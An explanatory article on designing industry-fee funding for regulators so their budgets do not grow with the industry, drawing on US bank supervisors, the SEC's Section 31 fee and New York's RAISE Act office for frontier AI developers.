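# How to fund a regulator from industry fees without giving it a stake in the industry's growth

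## Find what ties the budget to the industry's size

Governments fund regulators mainly through general taxation or through fees on the firms they regulate, so that banks, for example, pay for bank examiners and electricity companies pay for the energy commission. Fees spare taxpayers and put the cost of supervision on the businesses that make it necessary, but they can also give the regulator a stake in the industry's growth. If the fee is a percentage of the industry's sales or assets, the regulator's budget grows with the industry, and a rule that slows the industry down also leaves the agency that wrote it with less money.

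Fee funding is common. In 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, surveyed 57 economic regulators in fields such as energy, water, transport and communications. Half were funded by fees alone, 28% by the national budget alone and 22% by a mixture, according to the OECD's *Financial resources*.

Several methods can weaken the link between fees and growth, but many of them rely on a parliament or treasury with authority over the regulator. An international agency for artificial intelligence, if governments set one up, would have neither. Which method would help it, or any other regulator, depends on what ties its budget to the firms. There are three such ties, which are easy to confuse.

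### From fee to budget

Every fee has a base and a rate. The *fee base* is the quantity on which the regulator charges, such as securities sales, revenue, users or computing power. The *fee rate* is the charge per unit of that base, so

revenue = fee rate × fee base.

In US budget practice, the fee base has to come from the regulated industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections* describes the test as a "reasonable connection" between the payers and the agency that receives the money. Most fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey charge firms in their sector periodically, based on the firms' revenue or activity. Another 19% charge for particular acts, such as processing a licence application.

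The amount a regulator collects can differ from the amount it may spend. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says some agencies can use their fees only if Congress appropriates them, which means passing a law that permits a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. In Belgium, the finance ministry has levied a special excise duty on electricity and gas since 2022 and paid the energy regulator out of it, up to the budget that parliament has approved. If Belgians burned twice as much gas, the duty would bring in more money, but the regulator's spending limit would stay the same.

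*Budget elasticity* measures the connection as the percentage change in what a regulator may spend when the fee base changes by 1%. For example, an industry might have sales of $1 billion and a regulator that costs $10 million a year, and then double in size.

| Arrangement | Budget at sales of $1 billion | Budget at sales of $2 billion | Budget elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1% levy, regulator keeps the proceeds | $10 million | $20 million | 1 |
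| Fixed budget, fee rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | $10 million | $10 million | 0 |

The same elasticity also determines how much funding the regulator would lose by restraining the industry. Suppose it is considering a safety rule that would shrink the industry's sales by 5%. Its loss would be the elasticity times 5% times its budget, which is $500,000 a year under the fixed levy and nothing under the fixed budget.

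Real fee schedules often fall somewhere in between. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US banks with national rather than state charters. It gets no appropriation, so its spending has to follow its fees. About 99% of its 2004 funding came from charges on bank assets, according to *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (Blair and Kushmeider, 2006). Under the January 2004 schedule, a healthy bank with $20 billion in assets paid about $1.26 million per half-year, and one with $40 billion paid about $2.26 million. Doubling a bank's assets therefore raised its fee by about 80%, an elasticity of roughly 0.8. Doubling them again, to $80 billion, raised the fee by only 58%.

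When rates fall as a bank's assets grow, a merger can reduce the regulator's income even though the industry stays the same size. Blair and Kushmeider describe a holding company that owns five national banks with $700 million in assets each. In 2002 the five banks would have paid the OCC a total of $718,680. Merged into one bank with the same total assets, they would have paid $569,000, about a fifth less. A regulator's income can therefore change in ways that elasticity alone does not describe.

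Four in five fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey set their fees by cost recovery, the principle that fees should cover the regulator's costs and no more. Cost recovery alone doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what those costs will be. Ireland's utilities commission sets its own budget each year, without approval from government or parliament, and levies the industry to match. Across the survey, 43% of fee-funded regulators set the level of their own fee, 45% propose it to a parliament or ministry, and only 12% are not directly involved in the decision. There is more of a check on spending, since 91% of all the regulators surveyed submit their costs for approval before each budget cycle.

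### Growth, dependence and competition

Elasticity measures how much the regulator's budget grows when the industry grows. The budget can grow with the industry even when the fees come from ten thousand small payers, none of whom matters individually.

Dependence on a large payer is another matter. What counts there is *payer concentration*, the share of a regulator's income that comes from its largest payers. A firm that supplies 15% of the budget has a hold on the regulator even in an industry that is not growing at all, because 15% of the budget goes if the firm fails or leaves. (A regulator paid by a handful of AI developers would start out in this position.)

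Regulators compete for fee-paying firms when those firms can choose their regulator. An American bank can switch between a national and a state charter, which moves its fees from one agency to another even though the industry's size and the bank's health have not changed.

The devices weaken different ties between the budget and the industry. Deriving the fee rate from an already approved budget weakens the tie to growth, as do a cap, a budget fixed for several years and, when fee income falls, a reserve. These devices do less to reduce dependence on a large payer. If a firm that pays 15% of a fixed $10 million budget leaves, the remaining firms have to cover the whole sum, and their bills rise by 17.6%. The regulator keeps its budget, but every other payer has a new grievance and, if switching is possible, another reason to leave.

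Paying the fees into a treasury goes further, because the agency's spending then doesn't depend directly on any one firm's payment. The legislature may still cut the budget once it sees that the agency has fewer firms to supervise. Having another body set the fees stops a regulator from cutting them to attract firms, but the regulator can still compete by being lenient. None of the listed devices stops firms from choosing between regulators, and an agency may want to keep its jurisdiction for reasons other than money.

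### What happened in banking

Economists who study whether funding changes a regulator's conduct have often looked at American banks, because several agencies supervise similar banks but are funded differently (for example, Kisin and Manela's 2014 paper, *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*). The OCC and the states charge the banks they examine. The Federal Reserve is funded by interest from its Treasury securities and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) by the deposit insurance fund, and neither charges for examinations.

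The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the savings institutions it examined, and it depended heavily on the largest of them, Washington Mutual. The OTS was the main federal supervisor of the bank, which had $300 billion in assets and collapsed in September 2008. Senator Carl Levin put the bank's fees at 12 to 15% of the OTS budget at the hearing published as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). The fees came to at least $30 million a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, a summary of the subcommittee's later staff report. Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank.

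They wrote up the poor lending year after year, and each year the bank promised to do better. The OTS took no enforcement action until 2008. That February it lowered the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3, on a scale where 5 is worst, and in September it appointed a receiver. In a 2007 email about a lunch with the bank's chief executive, the agency's director, John Reich, called him "my largest constituent assetwise".

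All this fits the view that the fees made the regulator more patient, but it fits other explanations too. In an OTS email of September 2005, also among the hearing's exhibits, the writer found it hard to justify doing more than "constantly nagging" a bank that had not suffered real losses. GAO testimony from 2009, another exhibit, describes a similar pattern at other large institutions, where supervisors saw weaknesses but held back because the firms looked financially strong. Nothing in the record separates the effect of the $30 million from the effect of the bank's profits. The fees could have had this effect even without industry growth, because a single bank paid so much.

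The evidence that regulators compete for payers is firmer, at least on price. Blair and Kushmeider found that in 2002 a bank with $700 million in assets would have paid $159,000 a year to the OCC, $62,500 to North Carolina or $35,000 to South Dakota. States can charge less because the Fed and the FDIC share the work of examining state banks without charging for it. Twenty-eight national banks converted to state charters in 1994, and another 15 in 1995. The OCC then cut its fees several times, with the largest banks in mind, and suspended its inflation adjustment. It restored the adjustment in 2001, but only for the first $20 billion of a bank's assets. Tennessee caps its fee at what the OCC would charge a comparable national bank.

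Savings institutions moved in larger numbers. From 1990 a state-chartered savings and loan association had to pay both its state and the OTS, whereas a state-chartered savings bank under the FDIC paid only its state. State-chartered institutions under the OTS or its predecessor fell from 42% of the industry in 1984 to 8% in 2004, while those under the FDIC rose from 8% to 34%. Fees were not the only cause, since hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s and a 1989 law rewrote the rules for the survivors. Still, the shift gave regulators good reason to worry about their fees. Blair and Kushmeider feared that competition over fees would leave too little money for examinations, which is a different harm from leniency.

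*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) provides the best measurement of leniency itself. Supervisors are normally very hard to compare, because banks pick the one that suits them. But the Riegle Act of 1994 put state-chartered banks on a fixed rotation, with federal and state examiners taking turns every 12 or 18 months, so the same bank gets a grade from both on a schedule unrelated to its health. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. The federal-state gap was about 40% larger in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher.

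State supervisors charge fees and their federal counterparts on this rotation do not, so the more lenient examiners are also the ones the banks pay. The fees may not explain the leniency, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on fees, so they used bank size as a stand-in, since state fees rise with assets. They found state examiners about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger. But they acknowledge that a big bank also employs more local people, can leave the state more easily and is harder to understand. Local unemployment had a stronger effect, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with about 50% more leniency. Poorer examiners also mattered. The size of the state banking department's budget, relative to the assets it supervised, made no systematic difference.

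Support for the fee explanation weakened as the research went on. In an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) gave more prominence to the idea that state supervisors go easy on large fee-payers to stop them leaving, though they called their evidence on causes "far from conclusive". By 2013 the main explanation was concern for the local economy. The finding that state examiners are softer has held up better, and *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) builds on it, using the same rotation to estimate the effects of strict supervision in a crisis. Hirtle and Kovner's review of the wider literature, *Bank Supervision* (2020), calls the evidence on supervisors' incentives mixed and suggests that capture may not play a large part in the United States or Europe. However, the incentives it discusses are mostly examiners' hopes of a job at a bank, and a supervisor unaffected by those could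 still care about the agency's budget.

After the financial crisis, Congress abolished the OTS and moved the institutions it supervised, roughly 10% of all US depository institutions, to the OCC and the FDIC (João Granja and Christian Leuz, Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). *The Death of a Regulator*, by Granja and Leuz, found that supervision of these banks became stricter and that they increased their lending to small businesses by about 10% on average. So the OTS had been softer than its replacements, and its softness had not helped borrowers. Yet the OCC is also funded by bank fees, so fee funding alone cannot explain why it was tougher than the OTS. The OTS's dependence on a single bank might explain the difference, as might the mood after the crisis.

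None of these studies measures how industry growth affects a regulator's behavior. They compare banks or supervisors with each other, but a boom that lifts all bank assets raises every fee-funded supervisor's income at once, leaving no unaffected fee-funded supervisor for comparison. Because fee income rises with the industry's assets, it is reasonable to infer that a regulator would hesitate to restrain the industry's growth. Agencies' efforts to keep individual fee payers make this more plausible, but the Washington Mutual figures don't prove it.

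### Earmarked fees, general taxes and the need for more oversight

Economic theory gives limited help here. *Regulatory Finance in Alternative Models of Regulation* criticises earlier studies of regulation for ignoring how to account for the cost of the regulator's own services, and compares general funding with special charges on the regulated activity. Earmarking means that the charge on an industry goes to its regulator. It is usually defended as efficient because the firms that create the need for supervision pay for it, without a subsidy from the general taxpayer.

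Marette and Crespi (2005) modelled how best to fund an agency that monitors product quality. If every firm is likely to comply with the standard, the agency is best funded by a fee per firm, topped up from taxes as monitoring gets more expensive. If some firms are likely to cheat, penalties should fund it, with other sources added as costs rise. A flat fee per firm also has an advantage that their model doesn't cover. Revenue rises with the number of firms but not with their size, so the agency gains nothing when an existing firm doubles its sales.

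The efficiency argument assumes the regulator will behave well, and critics question that assumption. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports a concern that relying more on fees could change the incentives of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. It also describes a bill, H.R. 850, that would have sent most federal fees to the Treasury's general fund and had Congress fund the agencies through appropriations. The Regulatory Review's *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024) says that even the appearance of capture can damage public confidence, which may be a reason to restructure a fee or not to charge one. In December 2023 ACUS, the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, recommended that Congress and agencies consider how a fee might affect an agency's decisions before creating it.

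A regulator funded from general taxation depends on politicians for its budget. When the OECD asked regulators what threatened their funding, those on the national budget said their money could be diverted to other bodies or emergencies, while those funded by fees cited a downturn in the sector. Combining the two sources did not obviously help. Of the regulators that did so, 41% said they had lacked sufficient funds over the previous five years, a higher share than among those with a single source, though the combination may not have been the cause.

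Defenders of fees that rise with the industry reply, with good reason, that a larger industry needs more oversight and a regulator with a fixed budget will fall behind. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend argue that research on supervision has focused on distorted incentives and neglected staff shortages, and they note that supervisors have often been short of staff during major banking distress. The OCC's experience also supports this reply. The 90 largest banks held half of the industry's assets in 1992, but by the end of 2004 the 13 largest did. By then, each of the 25 largest national banks had a full-time team of up to 50 examiners, while the fee per dollar of assets fell as banks grew. A budget elasticity of zero, left unchanged for ten years, would have made this mismatch between fees and oversight work worse.

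But a fixed levy on sales does not match money to work either. An industry that doubles may need three times the inspectors, or hardly any more. A rule that shrinks sales by 5% may well need extra staff to enforce it, just as the levy brings in 5% less. The budget can still grow when its elasticity to the industry's size is low, as long as somebody outside the regulator decides on the growth after looking at the work. Even then, the budget can become tied to the industry's size again. If the legislature raises the budget by half every time the industry doubles, the elasticity is 0.5 in practice, whatever the statute provides, and the regulator will learn to expect the increase. But the legislature can at least look at hazards instead of sales, and it can raise the budget in a year when the industry shrinks.

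## Set the budget first and derive the fee rate from it

With a fixed fee rate, the regulator's income rises and falls with the size of the industry. With a *budget-first fee*, the regulator's spending is approved first, and the regulator then calculates the rate that will raise that amount.

### The calculation

1. A legislature, ministry or board approves the regulator's spending for the period.
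2. The regulator forecasts the fee base for the part of the period in which the new rate will apply.
3. It subtracts what it has already collected towards that period's budget, along with any surplus from the period before. If the last period fell short, it adds the shortfall.
4. It divides the remainder by the forecast to get the fee rate.
5. It charges firms at that rate.
6. At the end of the period it compares its income with the approved budget and carries the difference into the next calculation. This correction is the *true-up*.

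As a formula:

fee rate = (approved budget − already collected − surplus carried forward) ÷ forecast fee base

Suppose a regulator has an approved budget of $10 million and expects industry sales of $1 billion, so it sets the fee rate at 1%. If sales turn out to be $1.1 billion, it collects $11 million, which is $1 million too much. The true-up subtracts that $1 million from what the regulator needs to collect the next year. If the budget stays the same and the regulator expects sales of $1.1 billion again, the rate becomes ($10 million − $1 million) ÷ $1.1 billion, or 0.82%. Without the true-up, the rate would be 0.91% and the firms would never get their $1 million back.

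Budget elasticity falls to zero because the fee base cancels out. When the forecast is right and there is nothing to carry forward,

revenue = (budget ÷ fee base) × fee base = budget.

If a safety rule shrinks sales by 5%, for example, the fee rate rises by about 5.3% and the regulator still collects its $10 million budget. This assumes that whoever approves the budget ignores the industry's size.

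Sales forecasts are never exactly right, though. Income equals the budget multiplied by actual sales and divided by forecast sales, so if sales are 10% above forecast, income is 10% above budget. A regulator free to spend the extra would have an elasticity of 1 until the next forecast, and it would gain by forecasting low. A spending limit removes that incentive, the true-up returns the extra money to the firms, and a prescribed forecasting method makes the forecast harder to bias.

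### How the SEC came to use it

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock exchanges, brokers and companies that sell shares to the public, adopted this method after decades of charging a fixed rate. Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 imposes a fee on sales of listed shares and options on them. The exchanges pay the fee on trades they host, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, pays it on trades made elsewhere. Both recover the money from brokers, who usually pass the cost on to customers.

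Until 2002 only Congress could change the rate. In the 1990s it was 1/300 of 1%, or about $33 per $1 million of sales, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Transaction fees*. *Reforming the Section 31 Fee Framework* (2025), a staff report from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a policy research group, describes how trading then grew so much that the fees far exceeded the SEC's costs. Sales have kept growing, to about $228 trillion in 2025. At the old rate, fees that year would have been roughly $7.6 billion, three and a half times the SEC's budget.

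The over-collection gave the SEC little stake in the market's growth, because the fees on exchange trades went to the Treasury as general revenue. But it harmed investors, who paid far more than the cost of supervision.

Congress changed the system in two steps. In January 2002 it cut the rate to $15 per million and told the SEC to adjust it each year to reach target amounts that the statute listed for 2002 to 2011. Targets set years in advance can differ from the budgets that Congress later passes. Section 991 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, removed the list and required the SEC to match its collections to its "regular appropriation", the sum that Congress permits it to spend for the full year (University of Cincinnati College of Law, *Section 991 — Securities and Exchange Commission Match Funding*). The change took effect with the fiscal 2012 budget.

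The SEC has little discretion over the fee rate. It must use a prescribed forecasting method, consult the budget offices of Congress and the White House, and publish its estimates. It doesn't have to invite public comment on the rate, and courts cannot review it, so a firm that objects to the rate cannot delay it.

The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) sets out a full calculation. Congress had appropriated $2.149 billion, and the SEC had collected nothing towards it. To forecast sales, the SEC took about ten years of monthly data and worked out average daily sales over each run of eight months. It then estimated how each average depended on the two before it, and used that relationship to project forward, arriving at $1.011 trillion of sales per trading day. From April 4, when the new rate would start, to August 31, when the SEC's fee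 year ends, that came to $104.12 trillion. So

($2.149 billion − $0) ÷ $104.12 trillion = $20.64 per $1 million of sales,

which the SEC rounded to $20.60.

The SEC's budget has remained separate from market size in recent years. Securities sales were about 35% higher in 2025 than in 2024, yet the SEC's appropriation fell from $2.189 billion for fiscal 2025 to $2.149 billion for fiscal 2026. In its notice of the new rate, the SEC (2026) wrote that such adjustments "do not directly affect the amount of funding available to the SEC".

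### Why the rate swings

The budget has been steady, but the rate has not.

| Rate per $1 million of sales | In force | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | Until May 21, 2024 | Fiscal 2023 rate, kept on because the 2024 budget was late |
| $27.80 | May 22, 2024 to May 13, 2025 | Made up the 2024 shortfall, then stayed because the 2025 budget was late |
| $0 | May 14, 2025 to April 3, 2026 | Fees had already covered the 2025 budget, and the 2026 budget was late |
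| $20.60 | From April 4, 2026 | Five months of sales had to cover the whole 2026 budget |

Late budgets cause the swings. If Congress has not passed the SEC's full-year appropriation when the fiscal year starts on October 1, the old rate continues until 60 days after it passes. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation reports that Congress has finished on time only four times in about four decades, and that when it is late, the delay averages three to four months. The SEC (2024) gave the same explanation when it announced the jump to $27.80, saying that the rate had not risen at the start of the year and the appropriation had not arrived until March.

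A rate set to make up for a shortfall earlier in the year is far too high for a full year. Suppose the budget is always $120 million and sales are always $10 trillion a month, so that the right rate is $1 per million. If the rate starts at zero and can change only after eight months, the regulator has to raise the full budget in the last four months, which takes a rate of $3 per million. That rate stays in place for the first eight months of the next year and raises $240 million, twice the budget. The rate then drops to zero for the last four months, and the cycle starts again in the third year.

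How bad this gets depends on the share of the year's sales that take place before the new rate starts. Call that share *s*. Then

error in new rate = −(s ÷ (1 − s)) × error in old rate,

where each error is the gap between the rate and the one that would have been right all year. If *s* is below one half, the errors shrink from year to year. If it is above one half, they grow, and a rate that was too high gives way to one that is too low by even more. On the SEC's figures, *s* was about 69% in fiscal 2025 and 59% in fiscal 2026. The average delay in Congress puts it slightly above one half, because the 60-day wait comes on top and the SEC's fee year starts a month early, on September 1.

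The swings would be milder with a proper true-up. In April 2025 the SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2025) estimated that the SEC would have collected $3.523 billion by the time a new rate could start, against a budget of $2.189 billion. The formula gave a rate of −$23.40 per million, but the SEC could not charge a negative rate, so it set the rate at zero. The next year's calculation gave payers no credit for the surplus of about $1.33 billion. With full credit, the rate from April 2026 would have been about $7.80 per million instead of $20.60.

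Section 31 corrects the rate within a year but does not carry a surplus into the next one. By March 1, the SEC must determine whether sales are running at least 10% above or below the forecast, and if they are, it changes the rate on April 1. But this check on the current year's forecast doesn't help while last year's rate is still in force.

The $20.60 rate still applied at the start of December 2026. Congress had not finished the spending bills for fiscal 2027, and a stopgap law was keeping the government open until December 11, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the committee that writes those bills, expected another stopgap until February or March. Even a full-year budget signed on December 11 could not change the rate before February 9, 2027.

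By then the SEC will probably have collected too much again. If sales have stayed near the $1.011 trillion a day that it forecast, the $20.60 rate brings in about $21 million per trading day, or roughly $2.3 billion between September 1 and early February. The SEC asked for $1.9 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026). Unless trading has slowed or Congress appropriates considerably more than the SEC requested, the next rate will be zero.

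### What the swings cost, and two repairs

The swings in the fee rate are unfair to investors, since what they pay depends on when they sell. A pension fund that sold $100 million of shares in March 2026 owed nothing, while one that did the same in mid-April owed $2,060. The swings may also affect trading. *The Section 31 Fee Rollercoaster* (2026), by the stock exchange IEX, examines this possibility, concentrating on exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that trade like a single share.

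IEX measured the quoted spreads of three heavily traded funds, meaning the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell. Spreads narrowed from the first day of the zero rate in May 2025 and stayed narrower. They widened even more sharply when the fee returned in April 2026. IEX also compared trading volumes in the weeks before and after the April change. Funds lost volume relative to single stocks in every price band it considered, and the relative loss tended to be larger for higher-priced funds.

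That last pattern fits the way the fee works. The fee depends on the value of a sale, not the number of shares, so at $20.60 per million dollars it adds about one cent to the sale of a $500 share and about 0.04 cents to the sale of a $20 share. One cent is enough to matter to a firm that earns tiny margins on expensive fund shares.

The evidence on volumes is stronger than the evidence on spreads, because single stocks provide a comparison for volumes. The spreads have no comparison, and the market was calming down in May 2025 anyway. Average daily sales fell from $944 billion in April to $809 billion in May, according to the SEC. The evidence also covers only two rate changes, and IEX has an interest in the answer because it has to collect the fee from its members and benefits when they trade more.

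If IEX is right, the formula has another weakness, because it takes the fee base as given. A sharp rise in the rate could shrink the base and leave the regulator short of its target. A steadier rate would reduce that problem too.

IEX and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation both propose that the SEC set a new fee rate at the start of each fiscal year, even if Congress has not yet passed a budget, and reset it once Congress does. Until then, the Committee would base the rate on the amount the SEC has requested, whereas IEX would base it on the existing funding level. IEX's version seems safer because it never charges firms for spending that nobody has approved, although the request may be the better guide in a year when the budget is about to change a lot.

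The Committee would also let the SEC adjust the rate during the year, perhaps quarterly, and would require it to consult the firms that pay the fee about its forecasts. Consultation could improve the forecasts, but it gives those firms a say in a number that determines their bills. IEX's options include a minimum gap between resets, so that brokers don't have to change their systems twice in quick succession, and a fixed timetable, with resets every October and April or every quarter.

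Either repair would have made a large difference. A single full-year rate would have been about $12 per million in fiscal 2025 and about $8.40 in fiscal 2026. The actual rates over those two years were $27.80, zero and $20.60. Neither proposal includes a credit for a year-end surplus, so a regulator copying Section 31 should add one.

The Committee also complains that Section 31 charges only trades in shares and options, though the SEC oversees other markets too. Better timing would not fix this. Average daily trading in Treasury securities and corporate bonds was about $1.3 trillion in 2024, twice that in listed shares, and none of it was subject to the fee. Deriving the rate from the budget determines how much an industry pays in total, but not which firms pay or whether those that cause the most work pay the most.

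### The same method in an AI law

New York has applied budget-first funding to AI. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in amended form on January 1, 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers of frontier models. The law defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" developers, those with revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year, must pay a pro rata share of the office's operating expenses, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to the amendments, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

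New York's charge is simpler than the SEC's because the office can split a known bill among known firms. The SEC charges each sale as it happens, so it has to estimate how many sales there will be. New York's office would not need to forecast the AI market, because the firms' shares add up to the whole bill whether the industry grows or shrinks. It would still need a true-up if it billed firms for planned expenses and then spent more or less than planned.

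"Pro rata" means in proportion to some measure, and the choice of measure matters a great deal to the firms. For example, three large developers with revenues of $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion might fund an office that costs $10 million a year.

| Developer's revenue | Share by revenue | Equal share |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $6 million | $3.33 million |
| $15 billion | $3 million | $3.33 million |
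| $5 billion | $1 million | $3.33 million |

Shares could also depend on computing power or the number of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's guide mentions no formula for the shares. The department has broad power to make rules under the Act, so it may be able to choose the formula itself. A measure that tracks the office's workload, such as the number of models it has to review, would probably be fairer than revenue. But it would give a developer a small reason to release fewer models, or to describe two models as one.

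Under any of these measures, the office gains nothing when the developers' revenues double, but it is still exposed to the loss of a large payer. If the biggest developer in the example stopped offering its models in New York, the other two would have to cover the whole $10 million. With the fees split by revenue, their bills would rise to $7.5 million and $2.5 million. A developer that grows past the $500 million revenue threshold joins the payers and lowers everyone else's bill, so the established firms have a mild interest in seeing the law applied to newcomers.

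The office can recover unpaid assessments, and it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement that identifies it as a payer. A federal challenge to the law is a bigger threat to the office's income. A presidential order directs US agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a minimal national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers New York's a prime target.

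### Who decides the total

A fee set as a share of the office's operating expenses passes on to developers whatever the office spends, so protecting them and the public depends on who approves those expenses. If the office could approve its own spending, it might expand with the industry and charge the firms for it. The same is true of any fee derived from a budget.

Congress sets the SEC's budget. The SEC writes a budget request, which the President must pass on unaltered, but Congress can grant more or less. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that the agency's funding is "deficit neutral" because fees offset whatever Congress appropriates. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation expects that without this offset the SEC would find it harder to get money, because it would compete with everything else that taxpayers fund.

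Over the past twenty years the SEC's budget has grown from $760 million to $2.15 billion, so a matching rule does not by itself keep a budget small. More recently, Congress has not let the budget follow the market. The $2.149 billion for fiscal 2026 was still below the $2.25 billion that the Dodd-Frank Act had authorized for 2015. *The SEC’s Fiscal 2026 Budget Proposal* (2025) describes a request for flat funding with 447 fewer full-time posts, and the request for 2027 was 11% lower, during a boom in trading. This is good evidence that the budget is not tied to sales, but it also raises concerns about oversight. Jessica Magee, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, pointed out that the SEC already had more registered firms than its staff could cover, and that newly registered investment advisers might wait longer for their first examination.

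If the legislature raises the budget whenever the industry grows, the regulator again has a stake in that growth, even if the budget is set before the fee rate. This can be hard to notice because the rate may not change: if sales in the first example double to $2 billion and the budget doubles to $20 million, the rate stays at 1%. Anyone checking whether the budget is independent of industry growth therefore has to compare the approved budget with the fee base over several years.

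## Pay the fees into the treasury and let a legislature release the money

Approving a budget first does little good if the regulator can spend whatever extra the fees bring in. One way to prevent this is to let the regulator bill firms and collect the fees, but spend only what the legislature has appropriated. Extra income then doesn't raise the spending limit, as with Belgium's duty on electricity and gas.

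The first U.S. Congress paid customs officials out of the fees they charged, such as $2.50 for each ship of 100 tons or more that entered port, so officials earned more when ports were busier. By 1845, customs agents were keeping 15% of the duties they collected to cover their expenses, according to *Fees, Fines and Penalties* (Kosar, 2021). In 1849 Congress passed the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which requires officials to pay what they collect into the Treasury unless another law lets them keep it. Congress has since passed many such exceptions, which differ from agency to agency.

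### Who can spend the fees

US budget accounts record fees in two main ways. An *offsetting collection* goes into the agency's own spending account and reduces the net cost of its appropriation. Agencies can usually spend these collections without asking Congress again, as the Congressional Research Service explains. But Congress can limit them in the yearly appropriation act, according to GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013). An *offsetting receipt* goes into a separate account, and the agency generally cannot use it until Congress appropriates it.

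For example, a regulator might need $10 million a year and collect $12 million in a boom.

| | Agency keeps its fees | Offsetting collection with a $10 million limit | Offsetting receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross appropriation | None | $10 million | $10 million |
| Fees collected | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Agency may spend | $12 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net cost to taxpayers | $0 | $0, with $2 million held back | −$2 million (a gain) |

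The limit matters more than the type of account, because with a limit, an offsetting collection protects against the boom as well as an offsetting receipt.

A slump is different. Suppose the fees bring in only $8 million. If the general Treasury stands behind the appropriation, the regulator still spends $10 million and taxpayers cover the gap. If the law lets the regulator spend its fees *up to* the appropriation, then

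spending = the smaller of the appropriation and the fees collected,

and the regulator has to cut $2 million. Its budget elasticity is zero while fees exceed the appropriation and 1 once they fall below it. A regulator whose fees exactly match its $10 million appropriation would lose $500,000 by passing a safety rule that shrinks the fee base by 5%, the same as under a fixed levy. So a designer who wants the regulator to be willing to restrain the industry has to check what happens when fees fall, as well as when they rise.

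### Energy and communications

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission and gas pipelines, uses annual charges and filing fees to recover its full cost from the industries it regulates. It pays the money into the Treasury, which directly offsets its appropriation and brings the net amount to zero, according to FERC's *FY 26 Congressional Justification* (2025). FERC requested $532 million for fiscal 2025, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Releases Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Justification*. The budget schedule in OpenOMB's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* shows the offset at an early stage, with $232,582 of collections subtracted so far from an appropriation of $519.4 million.

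The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone and satellite companies, works in much the same way, but Congress writes the fee total into each year's appropriation. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated $416,112,000, told the FCC to collect exactly that much in regulatory fees, and provided that the appropriation would shrink to an estimated $0 as the fees came in. The total was 6.6% higher than the $390,192,000 required for fiscal 2025. The FCC has "no discretion" over the amount, according to its *Review of the Commission's Assessment and Collection of Regulatory Fees* (2026).

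The FCC adopted its 2026 fee schedule on August 26 and had to collect the money by the end of September, when the fiscal year closes. It therefore does most of the year's spending before the fees arrive. As the appropriation is worded, the general Treasury would cover any shortfall, which also protects the FCC's budget in a slump.

The FCC decides how to divide the total among the payers. It charges each sector according to how many staff work on it, whatever the sector's revenue. In 2026 it moved 61 positions, including lawyers and economists, from general overhead to particular sectors. As the FCC points out, any reduction for one group of payers means an increase for the others. Firms therefore have good reason to argue with each other about their shares, but they would have to go to Congress to get the total lowered.

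The FCC also charges application fees, such as when a company applies for a licence or renews one. These go to the Treasury's general fund and the FCC cannot spend them, so it gains no money by attracting more applications or approving them. GAO found that from fiscal 2008 the FCC also had no access to regulatory fees it collected above its appropriation.

### The patent office's reserve fund

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants patents and registers trademarks. It isn't a regulator in the usual sense, but it is funded entirely by fees from applicants and owners. Congress has tried to control those fees by letting the office spend them only up to an appropriated amount. Since 2011, any excess has gone into the Patent and Trademark Fee Reserve Fund, and only Congress can release it.

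For fiscal 2025 the limit was $4,195,799,000, and the office expected to collect $400 million more, according to OpenOMB's *Patent and Trademark Fee Reserve Fund* (2025). The 2025 appropriation law allowed the money in the reserve fund to remain available until spent, and the office planned to move $369 million of it into its own operating reserve (USPTO's *Budget Estimates, FY 2026*). For fiscal 2027 the office expects to collect $5.16 billion in fees, spend $4.97 billion and add $248 million to its reserves, according to USPTO's *Budget Estimates, FY 2027* (2026).

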